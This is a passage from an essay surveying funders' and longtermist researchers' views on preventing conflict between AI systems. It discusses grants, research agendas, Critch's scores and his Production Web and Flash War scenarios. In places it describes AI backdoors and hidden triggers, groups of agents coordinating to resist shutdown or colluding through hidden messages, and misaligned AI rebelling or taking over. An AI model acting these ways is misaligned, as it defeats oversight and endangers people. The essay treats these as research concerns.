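Wiblin was also sceptical about one proposed solution. He had noticed that people often describe a danger from AGI and then conclude that everything would be fine if someone solved the age-old problem of commitment. He compared this to relying on philosophers to produce a theory of consciousness. He called Shulman's idea of a jointly built third AI "a very big prize if we can make it work".

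Wiblin gave arguments on both sides. He suggested that people could test software many times and then trust every exact copy of it, which is impossible with a human negotiator. But he also raised backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave completely differently. Dafoe agreed that a backdoor could defeat even an inspection of the model's internal workings.

The word "initially" suggests that Wiblin's doubts had weakened by the time of the interview, but he didn't say how much, and he didn't advise listeners to work on cooperative AI. The podcast invitation shows that he found the subject worth discussing at length, but he also spent much of the episode on the history of technology and tests for dangerous AI capabilities.

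### How strong is the recommendation?

80,000 Hours' job board may also list vacancies in cooperative AI. Staff choose which jobs to include, so they think each one is worth considering. But the number of listings would mostly reflect who is hiring. A large AI company can advertise more safety jobs in a month than the small Cooperative AI Foundation is likely to offer in several years.

AI conflict is not on the list of problems, though 80,000 Hours could have included it, since preventing war between AI systems is a goal, like preventing AI-enabled power grabs. Interpretability is also missing, because it is a way of working on a problem rather than a problem itself, and one could explain the absence of cooperative AI the same way.

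80,000 Hours tells technical researchers that cooperative AI is an exciting approach and directs them to organisations that work on it, so it thinks the work is worth some people's careers. It comes closest to calling AI conflict prevention a priority when it says that s-risk work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But that statement covers all s-risks, including those unrelated to conflict, and 80,000 Hours still ranks several other problems higher.

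80,000 Hours says it ranks other problems higher because outcomes worse than extinction seem unlikely and because it knows of fewer good opportunities to prevent them. Researchers could change its mind about the opportunities by proposing better projects. Its view of the likelihood would be harder to change, because it gives no figure and nobody has a reliable way to estimate one.

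## Which other funders have put money into the work, and for what reasons?

Coefficient Giving, which provides most of 80,000 Hours' funding, also paid for research on AI conflict in 2019, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Since 2025, a British government agency, Google, an American science funder and others have provided much larger sums. These funders mainly want to know how large numbers of AI agents behave together, and conflict is only a small part of that.

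### Open Philanthropy's grant of 2019

Open Philanthropy's grant was $500,000 a year for two years. This could cover about half of the 2020 budget, which the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation, put at $994,000. The foundation's researchers had spent 2019 mainly on s-risks from conflicts involving advanced AI systems, so much of the money probably supported AI conflict prevention in the strict sense.

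In its published description of the grant, Open Philanthropy said that a major purpose was to encourage the foundation and similar groups to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". It also counted the grant as support for the effective altruism community. The grant therefore seems to be weaker evidence of endorsement than one would expect from a funder that was not suffering-focused.

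A funder that wanted shared objectives might have made the grant whatever it thought of AI conflict. In the earlier example, spending on AI conflict raised an observer's estimate from 30% to 63%, partly because a funder who didn't endorse the priority was only 10% likely to pay. If wanting shared objectives makes such a funder 30% likely to pay, the estimate rises only to 36%, the same as for ordinary uptake.

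### The communication guidelines

In the same year, the foundation worked out with Nick Beckstead how each side would write about the long-run future. Beckstead was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and one of the two people who investigated the grant.

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked suffering-focused authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall. They feared that a reader who expected a terrible future might conclude that human extinction would be good and try to bring it about. They also expected cooperation to bring benefits, including regular retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

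In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked other longtermists to highlight beliefs that matter to suffering-focused people "even if they may be of secondary importance to you", for example by acknowledging that humanity could survive and still have a very bad future. One of his four examples of how this might happen is "conflict involving AGI systems". Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours endorsed these guidelines, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman.

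This is close to what Ord calls moral trade, and unlike most such concessions, it left a written record. It also makes some later evidence harder to interpret. Someone who endorsed the guidelines and mentions AI conflict sympathetically may consider it a priority, or may be drawing attention to it while ranking other problems higher. The Effective Altruism Foundation hoped the guidelines would lead to better coverage of s-risks in popular material and gave 80,000 Hours' job board as an example.

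Beckstead's guidelines could make sympathetic remarks about AI conflict more common, but those remarks should still be sincere. He told authors not to treat ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be, and not to support proposals they found unpromising.

Simon Knutsson, a critic of the foundation's guidelines, wrote that he had gathered from a conversation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if the foundation had not written them (Knutsson, 2019). He asked Open Philanthropy whether this was so, and a spokesman replied that it had nothing to add to the published description of the grant. Knutsson also asked Stefan Torges, who co-wrote the guidelines, and Torges said he couldn't share any more information.

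These replies don't settle the question. The foundation did see a connection: in its review of 2019, it gave the grant as an example of the interest from major funders that it expected the guidelines to bring. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

The same review describes a workshop called "Preventing disvalue from AI", which the foundation held near San Francisco in May 2019. The 21 attendees were researchers on AI safety and strategy from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI. On average, they said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. Endorsement requires this kind of comparison with the alternatives, but the rating covers two and a half days of their time rather than a career, and people who expected the workshop to be useless would probably not have attended.

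The workshop also took place three months before DeepMind's researchers had a first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The foundation didn't name the participants, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on that paper. But the two groups may have been in contact earlier than the paper's citations suggest, so it is a little less certain that DeepMind's researchers developed their concern independently.

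A web search by name found no Open Philanthropy grants to CLR or the Cooperative AI Foundation. This is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought the work unimportant, because one search can miss grants and because Macroscopic's support for both organisations gave other donors less reason to fund them.

### A joint fund for the safety of many agents

On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is supporting them. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that funds unconventional research, and the British government set up ARIA to fund ambitious research.

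The partners offer grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Universities and charities anywhere in the world could apply, and companies could join a project but not lead one. The partners planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but web and news searches found no announcement.

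The funding partners did not publish how much each would contribute. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, and the Cooperative AI Foundation told applicants that one partner or a group of partners would pay for each successful project.

The partners' main argument is that testing AI systems one at a time isn't enough. Most groups of agents today work for a single person or company, but agents with different owners are beginning to deal with one another. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents will soon communicate, negotiate and trade. It warns that large groups can suddenly develop new behaviour that nobody has the tools to predict. Its two examples of what might go wrong are an unpredictable flurry of economic activity and new security problems.

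The partners also think companies will solve some of these problems without help and neglect others, so they ask whether each proposal gives a clear reason why companies are unlikely to do the work. Wiblin had raised a similar objection with Dafoe, that the market would produce cooperative AI anyway, and asking this question is a practical way to deal with it.

### The four research areas

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the research the partners want. The first area is building realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, where many agents can interact for long periods without endangering anyone. Doing this with the best models is expensive, so one suggestion is to train smaller models that behave like them to use instead.

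The second area is the science of how a group's behaviour depends on its members. A group may be able to do something dangerous that none of its agents could do alone, such as coordinating to resist shutdown. The partners are also interested in whether groups have "phase transitions", in which a small change, such as adding a few agents, suddenly alters how the whole group behaves.

The third area is infrastructure, the systems that let agents identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. Systems designed for people may not work for agents, because agents are easy to copy. For example, if an agent got a bad reputation for cheating its partners, its owner could delete it and send out an identical copy under a new name.

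Researchers in the fourth area would look for ways to oversee groups of agents after companies have deployed them. They might detect agents colluding through hidden messages, trace a failure back to the agent that caused it, or build circuit breakers that slow a group down when it becomes unstable. Circuit breakers could help with the flash escalation that Scharre fears between automated forces, though the partners don't mention military uses.

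None of the four areas is specifically about conflict. The word appears once in the call, in a summary of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that lists it among several kinds of failure. The partners also cite Clifton's 2020 agenda as one of 13 earlier works that their approach builds on.

The work on commitments in the third area comes closest to CLR's concerns. The partners want methods that let agents bind themselves without an outside enforcer, including promises that each side makes on condition that the other does the same. They cite Tennenholtz's work on programs that read each other's code, and they list threats among the risks of letting one agent act for another. They also ask for ways to settle disputes and to renegotiate or end agreements peacefully. A project on safe Pareto improvements would probably fit this part of the call.

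### What the joint fund leaves out

Other work on AI conflict would be harder to fit. The partners exclude simple games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so an experiment like Stastny and colleagues' on the game Bach or Stravinsky might not qualify. They also exclude purely conceptual work and research on the alignment of individual systems, which rules out most of CLR's agenda on model personas.

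They also won't pay to make individual agents more cooperative if the researchers test them only alone or in pairs. That makes sense for someone worried about markets with millions of agents. But two AI systems would be enough for a catastrophic war, and training one of them not to be spiteful might prevent it.

These exclusions don't single out CLR's work. The fund is for multi-agent safety rather than cooperative AI in Dafoe's broad sense, and the partners also turn away projects meant mainly to help people cooperate, or to make AI more cooperative without a clear safety reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation had funded two Harvard projects on helping people reach joint decisions, and neither would have been eligible.

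Most of the partners don't depend on a suffering-focused donor, so they presumably have their own reasons for wanting this research. The spread of AI agents explains most of those reasons. Google has a commercial interest in agents that deal reliably with other companies' agents. Schmidt Sciences is partly curious about how groups of agents work. Its *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a pilot programme that paid for GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents. Such a platform might be useful even to linguists with no interest in AI safety.

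### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA has its own programme on how AI agents can make deals safely. ARIA puts the budget at nearly £50 million, about six times the joint fund.

The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, starts from the economic idea of transaction costs. Making a deal takes time and money, because people have to find a partner, agree on terms and make sure both sides keep to them. These costs prevent many deals that would benefit everyone. For example, no household would negotiate with a delivery company over two pence worth of pollution from a van, but the household's AI agent could negotiate a fee with the van's agent in an instant.

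Obadia and Greco hope that cryptography and secure hardware will let agents make such deals with strangers. An agent could prove that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, or prove that it has deleted private data. Lenders could then check a borrower's finances without keeping a copy of her records.

The programme has three parts. In an "arena", agents built by different teams will try to complete tasks without breaking security rules, while other agents try to trick them into breaking those rules. Innovate UK Business Connect, which publicises public funding, lists a contract of up to £10 million to build the arena. The other two parts fund open-source tools and fundamental research. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a team can receive between £100,000 and £3 million for a project of 3 to 18 months.

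Some of this could help prevent AI conflict. If two AI systems disagree about who would win a fight, each may refuse to reveal its strength because the other could use the information against it. If a system could prove that it has at least a certain number of drones without showing where they are, both systems might estimate the outcome more accurately. Better ways to make commitments could also help a growing power promise not to reopen a deal later, which would give its rival less reason to attack first.

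Obadia and Greco divide what agents need into intelligence, alignment and coordination. They leave the first two to the AI industry and think they can make progress on coordination even with "misaligned" agents. This resembles one of Clifton and his colleagues' conditions for technical work on conflict to be useful, which is that researchers can reduce conflict even between systems they have failed to align. The two programmes also share people and ideas. Obadia and Greco cite work by Conitzer and Oesterheld on the foundations of cooperative AI and thank Hammond for his help.

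But they want the programme to create economic and social value and to support a world of many agents instead of a single agent that controls everything. They don't present it as a way to prevent AI systems from fighting. One of their open questions is how Britain can capture some of the value. In February 2026 they dropped game theory from the core research topics, although the removed section was more about finding good strategies than about avoiding fights.

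Their list of dangers includes surveillance, leaks of private information, and agents that use cryptography to collude against people. It doesn't include the danger, raised by both Clifton and the DeepMind researchers, that better commitments could make threats more believable.

ARIA would therefore still have nearly all its reasons for funding the programme even if its staff thought a war between AI systems was impossible. The programme is good evidence that a public funder will pay for tools that might reduce conflict, but it does little to show that ARIA ranks conflict prevention highly.

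### The Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute, which has supported the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives out $5 million a year to improve the chances that a future with advanced AI goes well. In 2025 it stopped taking general applications and asked for projects in 39 specific areas, according to one of its newsletters. It grouped these into four categories: "safe multi-agent scenarios", security technology, automated research and forecasting, and neurotechnology. The newsletter does not break down the funding by category.

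Foresight has a reason, which other funders may not share, to care about relations between AI systems. Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, argues that people have paid too little attention to futures in which power is spread among many AI systems. Clifton granted that a single dominant AI would have no rivals to fight, so someone who hopes for a more decentralised future has a particular reason to want AI systems to avoid conflict.

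That would be an upside-focused reason to prevent AI conflict, and perhaps a strong one. But Foresight's short description of the category mentions preventing collusion and improving group coordination, not wars or threats. A funder could want both without expecting AI systems ever to fight.

### How large are the sums?

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
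| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Foundation | $1 million over two years | Research and general operations | More emphasis on aims that different value systems share |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | Projects in 39 areas | $5 million a year for all areas | Safe multi-agent scenarios, as one of four categories | A better chance that a future with advanced AI goes well |
| 2025–26 | ARIA | Research teams and a contractor for the arena | Nearly £50 million | Secure coordination between AI agents | Economic and social value from cheaper, safer deals |
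| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with Google.org | Universities and charities | Up to $10 million | Safety of many interacting agents | Risks that companies are unlikely to deal with themselves |

Adding up these amounts doesn't give the total funding for the field. ARIA may be paying its part of the joint fund out of the Scaling Trust budget, and nobody has said how much of Foresight's money goes to multi-agent work. The table also leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two other grantmakers concerned with the long-run future, so it doesn't show whether they have supported work on AI conflict.

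Only the smallest amount in the table went to an organisation that worked mainly on AI conflict. Open Philanthropy has since spent far more on other kinds of AI safety work. In 2025, it recommended $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on the safe development of AI. That is about 17 times as much per year as the Effective Altruism Foundation received.

Schmidt Sciences also supports alignment research as one of many backers of the Alignment Project. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced £27 million in total for the project, more than three times the size of the joint fund for research on interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences and Google also helped pay for an earlier AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That fund, for research on advanced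 AI models and how to test them, was about as large as the joint fund.

ARIA divides its money more evenly. Its other large AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million, according to the grants website Granted AI, so Scaling Trust is nearly as big. ARIA evidently considers coordination between agents a major subject, and it came to that view without being paid by a suffering-focused donor. These figures cover single programmes, not the funders' total spending on AI safety, and they don't show how much ARIA or Schmidt Sciences would pay to prevent AI systems from fighting.

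The joint fund's awards could provide better evidence. Suppose it receives two equally good proposals, one on preventing threats between AI systems and one on detecting faults in online marketplaces. If Schmidt Sciences or ARIA paid for the work on threats, it would be choosing to spend its own money on AI conflict prevention over an equally good alternative. If only the Cooperative AI Foundation paid, the money would probably come from Macroscopic again.

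## Which longtermists support the work without a special focus on suffering?

The partners in the joint fund have published what research they want, but not how they rank it against other ways to make AI safer. Individual researchers sometimes share more about their priorities. In 2020 Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave ten fields of AI research scores out of 10 for how much they would help humanity survive.

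### From extinction to many agents

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe 29 research directions that could reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They focus on extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that survival matters. Their case doesn't depend on how anyone weighs happiness against suffering, and a reader could accept it without being a longtermist.

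They sort the directions by how many people and AI systems each involves. Twelve deal with one person and one system, such as an assistant that should do what its owner asks. Eight deal with one person or company in charge of many systems, and five with many people who share one system. Only four deal with many people and many systems. That group would include rival armies that each rely on their own AI, and most of what worries CLR.

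The two researchers picked directions for variety and declined to rank them, so these numbers don't show which ones they consider important. Critch ranked fields five months later in a post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. About half his reason for writing it was a worry that alignment research, which usually deals with one person and one system, won't be enough. He called this one of his top priorities.

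Critch grants that it is sensible to start with one person and one AI system. But he fears that alignment researchers are being slow to think about the problems of many people and many systems. AI researchers earlier made the same mistake with safety, which they were slow to think about because they treated more powerful AI as a step towards safe and useful AI.

He expects neglect for several reasons. Companies need products that do what customers want, so they will pay for much of the work on one person using one system. Harm that arises between systems often has no single culprit, which makes it harder to punish by law. Agents busy dealing with each other also have less attention for anyone outside the deal.

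The number of decisions makes this worse. If AI systems make a certain kind of decision a million times, and any one of those decisions could cause a disaster, people need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't to be just 55% sure that none will.

### Critch's scores

Critch calls his scores entirely subjective. A higher score for neglect means that a field gets less attention than he thinks it should.

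| Field | People and AI systems | Helpfulness to existential safety (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one system | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 |
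| Side-effect minimisation | One person, one system | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | No people, one system | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No people, many systems | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | No people, one system | 1 | 3 |
| Preference learning | One person, one system | 1 | 1 |

Critch gives a surprisingly low score of 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many of DeepMind's cooperative AI researchers came from this field, and it looks like the obvious place to study AI conflict. But Critch expects it mostly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger people.

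Critch makes a partial exception for research on how separately trained agents can cooperate in competitive settings, which could prevent "destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems" that do collateral damage to humanity. This research is very close to AI conflict prevention, and Stastny and colleagues' experiments with the game Bach or Stravinsky would probably qualify. But Critch doesn't score it separately, and he warns that machines could also learn to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

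The fields he scores highly would help people and institutions keep control of AI and make decisions together. He values interpretability partly because institutions that rely on AI may become opaque to one another, which would make cooperation harder. For example, two governments that could inspect each other's military AI would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

He compares the accountability of AI companies with that of drug companies. A drug company needs certification to make a synthetic virus and must let outsiders audit its safety procedures. In 2020 an AI company could build something just as dangerous in private and set its own rules.

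Computational social choice is the study of how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into one decision. Critch expects companies to sell well-aligned AI widely, and the world then to move too fast for people to monitor. He thinks other algorithms will have to help govern it, and that someone needs to work out in advance whose wishes those algorithms should follow and how.

In all these fields, he wants researchers to prepare solutions before governments ask for them. A company can tell lawmakers that their demand is impossible to meet if the technique is ten years away, but that excuse is harder to make once the technique exists.

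Critch gives preference learning, which teaches AI what people want, a score of only 1. He thinks alignment research in general does little for existential safety, because it lets companies release powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. So he does make the comparison that endorsement requires, and he ranks alignment below a broad set of work on governance and coordination, but most of that work isn't about stopping AI systems from fighting.

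### Disasters without a culprit

Critch thinks most of the existential risk from AI comes from many agents interacting in complicated ways. On this view, humanity could die out even if no single system had clearly gone wrong. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several ways this could happen.

In one scenario, the "Production Web", companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that automate fastest make better deals, so the others have to follow. Automated mines, builders and factories begin to trade mainly with one another, and they sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can show a court any harm. By the time people realise that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

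The result is the same in each of Critch's versions, even when engineers lose their jobs before managers or the banks automate instead of falling behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off for a while. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little, because competition drives the process. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this.

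The Production Web is a disaster caused by competition, but it needn't involve any fighting. In the fastest version, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they agree to divide the planet and the space above it between them to avoid conflict. They keep the peace, at least for a while, but everyone still dies. For someone who wants humanity to survive, even complete success at preventing AI conflict would not be enough in this story.

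Another story, "Flash War", is much closer to CLR's concern. Two countries build AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and, unlike Petrov in 1983, they believe the false warning. More reliable detectors would help, but Critch also blames the practice of deterring threats with threats, which better detectors would not end.

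Critch gives no probabilities for these stories, but they explain his scores. Accountability and shared decision-making could help with both the Production Web and Flash War, whereas keeping AI systems from fighting helps mainly with Flash War. He considers work on many-agent problems, which include AI conflict, a priority because he wants humanity to survive. He was also pleased by *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which he considered a rare meeting between people who study existential risk and people who study multi-agent systems.

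### Backup plans for misaligned AI

Lukas Finnveden starts from the possibility that alignment fails. In Forethought's series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), he lists useful projects other than alignment. Forethought, where MacAskill works, studies how society should handle very fast progress in AI. The lists cover governance during explosive growth, better collective reasoning and the rights of digital minds. The final one, *Project Ideas: Backup Plans & Cooperative AI* (2024), comes closest to CLR's work.

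If people lose control of AI, Finnveden would still prefer some kinds of misaligned AI to others. He wants to know which kinds are better and whether developers could make them more likely. For example, training that fails to make a system obedient might still keep it from becoming spiteful.

An AI system would be easier to make a deal with if it had no spite, or if it cared less about each extra unit of resources the more it already had. Finnveden imagines a moment when misaligned AI has a real chance of taking over but humanity can still resist, and he hopes the two sides would find a settlement that both prefer to war. He also considers how such systems might treat distant alien civilisations and other misaligned AI on Earth, though he thinks there is less reason to care about the other AI systems' goals. Most of the conflict he wants to prevent therefore involves people, or beings who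 may share some of their values.

He also thinks that sparing people would take up few of an expanding AI's resources. Our solar system is a negligible part of what such an AI could reach, so one that cared about people only slightly might leave them enough to live very well.

Finnveden would be especially excited to see a few projects in cooperative AI, including tests of whether language models can adopt surrogate goals and keep them when designing their successors. He would also like AI to help with negotiations that involve too many parties or options for people to handle. Some of his favourite projects examine how training shapes a model's personality, including whether models trained only on win-or-lose games become spiteful. CLR now does similar work in its research on model personas.

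In his series, he doesn't rank these projects against those on his other lists. He says he has less to say about cooperative AI, partly because others had already written about it. He thinks any of his backup plans would turn out much worse than successful alignment, but a backup plan could still be the best use of the next dollar.

Finnveden's reasons don't require a suffering-focused view. He wants people and others to get more of what they themselves want. But he thanks Clifton and Oesterheld for discussions, so his support is better evidence that CLR's ideas can persuade outsiders than that outsiders reach those ideas independently.

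### Rohin Shah's preference for alignment

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discussed the *Nature* commentary by Dafoe and co-authors in his Alignment Newsletter, where he gives his own views and not his employer's. He thought AI that cooperates well should be less likely to fall into conflict, failed bargains or rash commitments. He also thought that AI that cooperates well with people should be easier to align, and that AI might help others cooperate on problems such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

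Shah agreed that all of this would probably make the world better. He wanted AI systems to avoid conflict, but he felt best about helping others to cooperate, because he saw the most room for improvement there.

Shah was less sure about the methods. The commentary promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning, but he suggested that it might be better to train a large language model and then use human judgements to make it cooperative. Companies now train chatbots in roughly this way. Dafoe would reply that this makes them nice without making them skilful negotiators.

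In the same issue, Shah summarised some of CLR's research. One post uses a game in which a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder can accept the offer or leave both players with nothing. Suppose a responder always rejects anything below $4. She may be building a reputation, or may have committed herself never to accept an unfair split. The proposer can't tell which from repeated play, however long it goes on. But if they play only once more, a proposer who thinks she was only building a reputation will offer her $1 and expect her to take it. If she has made a commitment, she will reject the offer and both will get nothing.

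Shah explained this work clearly and gave an opinion on the commentary but not on the work itself. That is weak evidence of anything, since he may have had nothing to add. In a more direct reply to Critch's arguments, he said his best guess was that, other things being equal, technical researchers would currently do more good by working on alignment. He understood Critch to think that companies' ordinary incentives would mostly solve alignment, while governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed at least with that ranking of the two problems. But he thought the choice between them mattered less than which one a person found more interesting.

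Shah therefore supports the work without making it his priority, and his reason is unrelated to how bad conflict would be.

### Why threats matter to people who want a great future

MacAskill and Moorhouse approach the subject hoping for a very good future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that such a future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to agree on what it looks like. They think the most realistic way to reach it is for groups with different values to trade. If most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want.

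If groups can bargain like this, they can also threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he may consider the outcome worse than if Alice had never existed.

Many moral views imply that even a small number of carried-out threats could ruin the future. Some of these views limit how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. Suppose good things can add at most 100 units of value, and people reach that limit by spending 99% of resources on them. If the other 1% goes into carrying out threats and subtracts 150, the future is worth −50, which is worse than no future at all.

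Someone with this view might treat a little happiness and a little suffering as equally important, but once the future is large enough, she has much the same reason as CLR to prevent the worst outcomes first. On a view with no such limit, where good and bad things count equally, the same threats might reduce the future's value by only about 2%. MacAskill and Moorhouse are highly uncertain which view is right, which is an important part of their case for taking threats seriously.

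The danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is almost the same as the one CLR describes, although the parties could be people with advanced technology as well as AI systems. They also cite Baumann's work on surrogate goals. In his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that threats might be quite hard to prevent. Neither proposes a way to prevent them. They say there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Published work may therefore be a poor guide to how seriously longtermists take the problem.

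### What Forethought puts on its lists

Threats are much less prominent in Forethought's practical advice. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published on the same day as the essay on threats, is MacAskill's survey of what people could do. He recommends preventing AI-enabled dictatorship, slowing the fastest stage of AI progress and working out what rights AI should have, among other things, but doesn't list threats or conflict between AI systems as a separate item. He includes war among the catastrophes that could kill billions of people without ending humanity, and worries that the survivors would be less trusting and cooperative.

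MacAskill lists commitment technology and trade between people with different values as research topics, and refers readers to Finnveden's work on misaligned AI. If such an AI took over, its values could determine whether it built something worthwhile or tortured simulations of its enemies. MacAskill warns that he hasn't vetted his suggestions deeply and doesn't know which are the most valuable, so leaving a topic out is not a considered judgement against it.

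*Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which Forethought published in March 2026, describes eight projects in rough order of how excited its authors are about them. The first is an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems. Its tests would cover how systems behave when many of them interact, which might reveal a tendency to make threats or act out of spite.

An organisation to broker deals with AI systems that may be misaligned ranks fourth. The deals would give those systems a reason to admit misalignment and help with alignment. Tools for coordination rank sixth. One example is an AI that could check whether a country is keeping an arms-control agreement without revealing the country's other secrets. That could reduce the uncertainty about strength that Clifton lists as a cause of war. None of the eight is specifically about preventing conflict between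 AI systems.

Forethought's published ranked list is limited to concrete projects that readers might not have thought of, and some people there disagree with the order. A research programme on threats might not have qualified even if everyone at Forethought thought it important. Still, the list omits the subject, even though people who work there wrote that preventing threats is worth some sacrifice.

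Forethought has done more on conflict between AI and people. In an article in Forethought's research list, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill argue for training AI to be averse to risk. Suppose an AI values resources at the square root of their amount, and a rebellion would give it a 10% chance of 100 units and otherwise nothing. The rebellion is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to it, so it would rather have a guaranteed payment of 4 units, which is worth 2. An AI that values every unit equally would expect 10 units from rebelling and turn the payment down. People could therefore keep the peace with the risk-averse AI by offering it a fairly small payment.

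Another article on the list, by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, addresses a much more distant problem. If humanity sends probes to other stars and lets each colony govern itself, one colony might grab resources, endanger the whole galaxy or create astronomical suffering, and the others would be too far away to stop it. Delaney and Taylor propose that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a few universal rules. Enforcement would also let distant colonies trade with each other. Taylor is apparently the same Mia Taylor who helped lead CLR until August 2025, so this article is weaker evidence of what other longtermists would have worked on by themselves.

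### Institutions and surveys

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford gave conflict less prominence. Its agenda on AI lists extinction, the disempowerment of humanity and dictatorship as possible catastrophes. It also includes the question of whether AI will make war between great powers more likely, and cites Conitzer and Oesterheld on how AI systems might interact. The institute welcomes research on all these topics and on which AI risks deserve priority, but it doesn't rank the risks itself.

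A survey could show how common each of these opinions is, but the one that Critch and Krueger report did not measure this. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted it in 2016 among researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of those who answered, 48% thought society should give research on minimising the risks of AI more priority than it did, and 12% thought it should give less. The question covered the risks of AI in general, so a respondent could have wanted far more safety work but none on conflict. Few of the respondents may have been longtermists.

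A more useful survey would ask longtermists how they would divide another $1 million among alignment, AI conflict prevention and other causes, and how that division would change if Macroscopic stopped funding conflict prevention. It would also ask how much weight they give to suffering, so that readers could separate CLR's natural supporters from everyone else.

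## Why do other longtermists decline to make it a priority?

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks AI conflict would be harmful. Longtermists who prioritise other work usually expect capable AI to avoid most conflict without help, prefer to improve human institutions, worry that the research could backfire, or think extinction is more likely.

### Will capable AI learn to cooperate anyway?

A superintelligent AI shouldn't need people to teach it the mathematics of bargaining. If the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is true, such systems could settle all their disputes, and people could concentrate on alignment and leave conflict to the AI.

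Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two ways AI systems might avoid war that people can't use. A system could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy until the rival understood the system's commitments. Two systems could also build a successor to carry out their treaty, much like the third AI in Shulman's proposal. Neither method has to be perfect, because rivals on the brink of war only need to trust the arrangement enough to prefer it to fighting.

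Dafoe attributes the hypothesis to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, but both have made more cautious statements. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in a technologically mature society rivals could fairly easily get AI advice they trust, since each could train its own system from textbook knowledge. But he thought the early cases would be "really hard". A country behind in AI can't properly check the leader's system, and the leader won't want to hand it over, because much of its bargaining power comes from having it.

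Shulman compared this to Russia and China being unable to find every hidden flaw in Windows. As a partial solution, he suggested that a weaker AI might be able to cross-examine a stronger one and force it to reveal the truth, since checking an argument is easier than coming up with one. He also urged governments to fund research on detecting hidden loyalties in AI. They have a strong motive to do so, because no army wants a contractor to have a code word that turns the army's own AI against it. This suggests that philanthropists may not need to pay for all of this research.

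Christiano told Critch in 2021 that he expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people. People have fought many wars, so this does not imply near-perfect cooperation.

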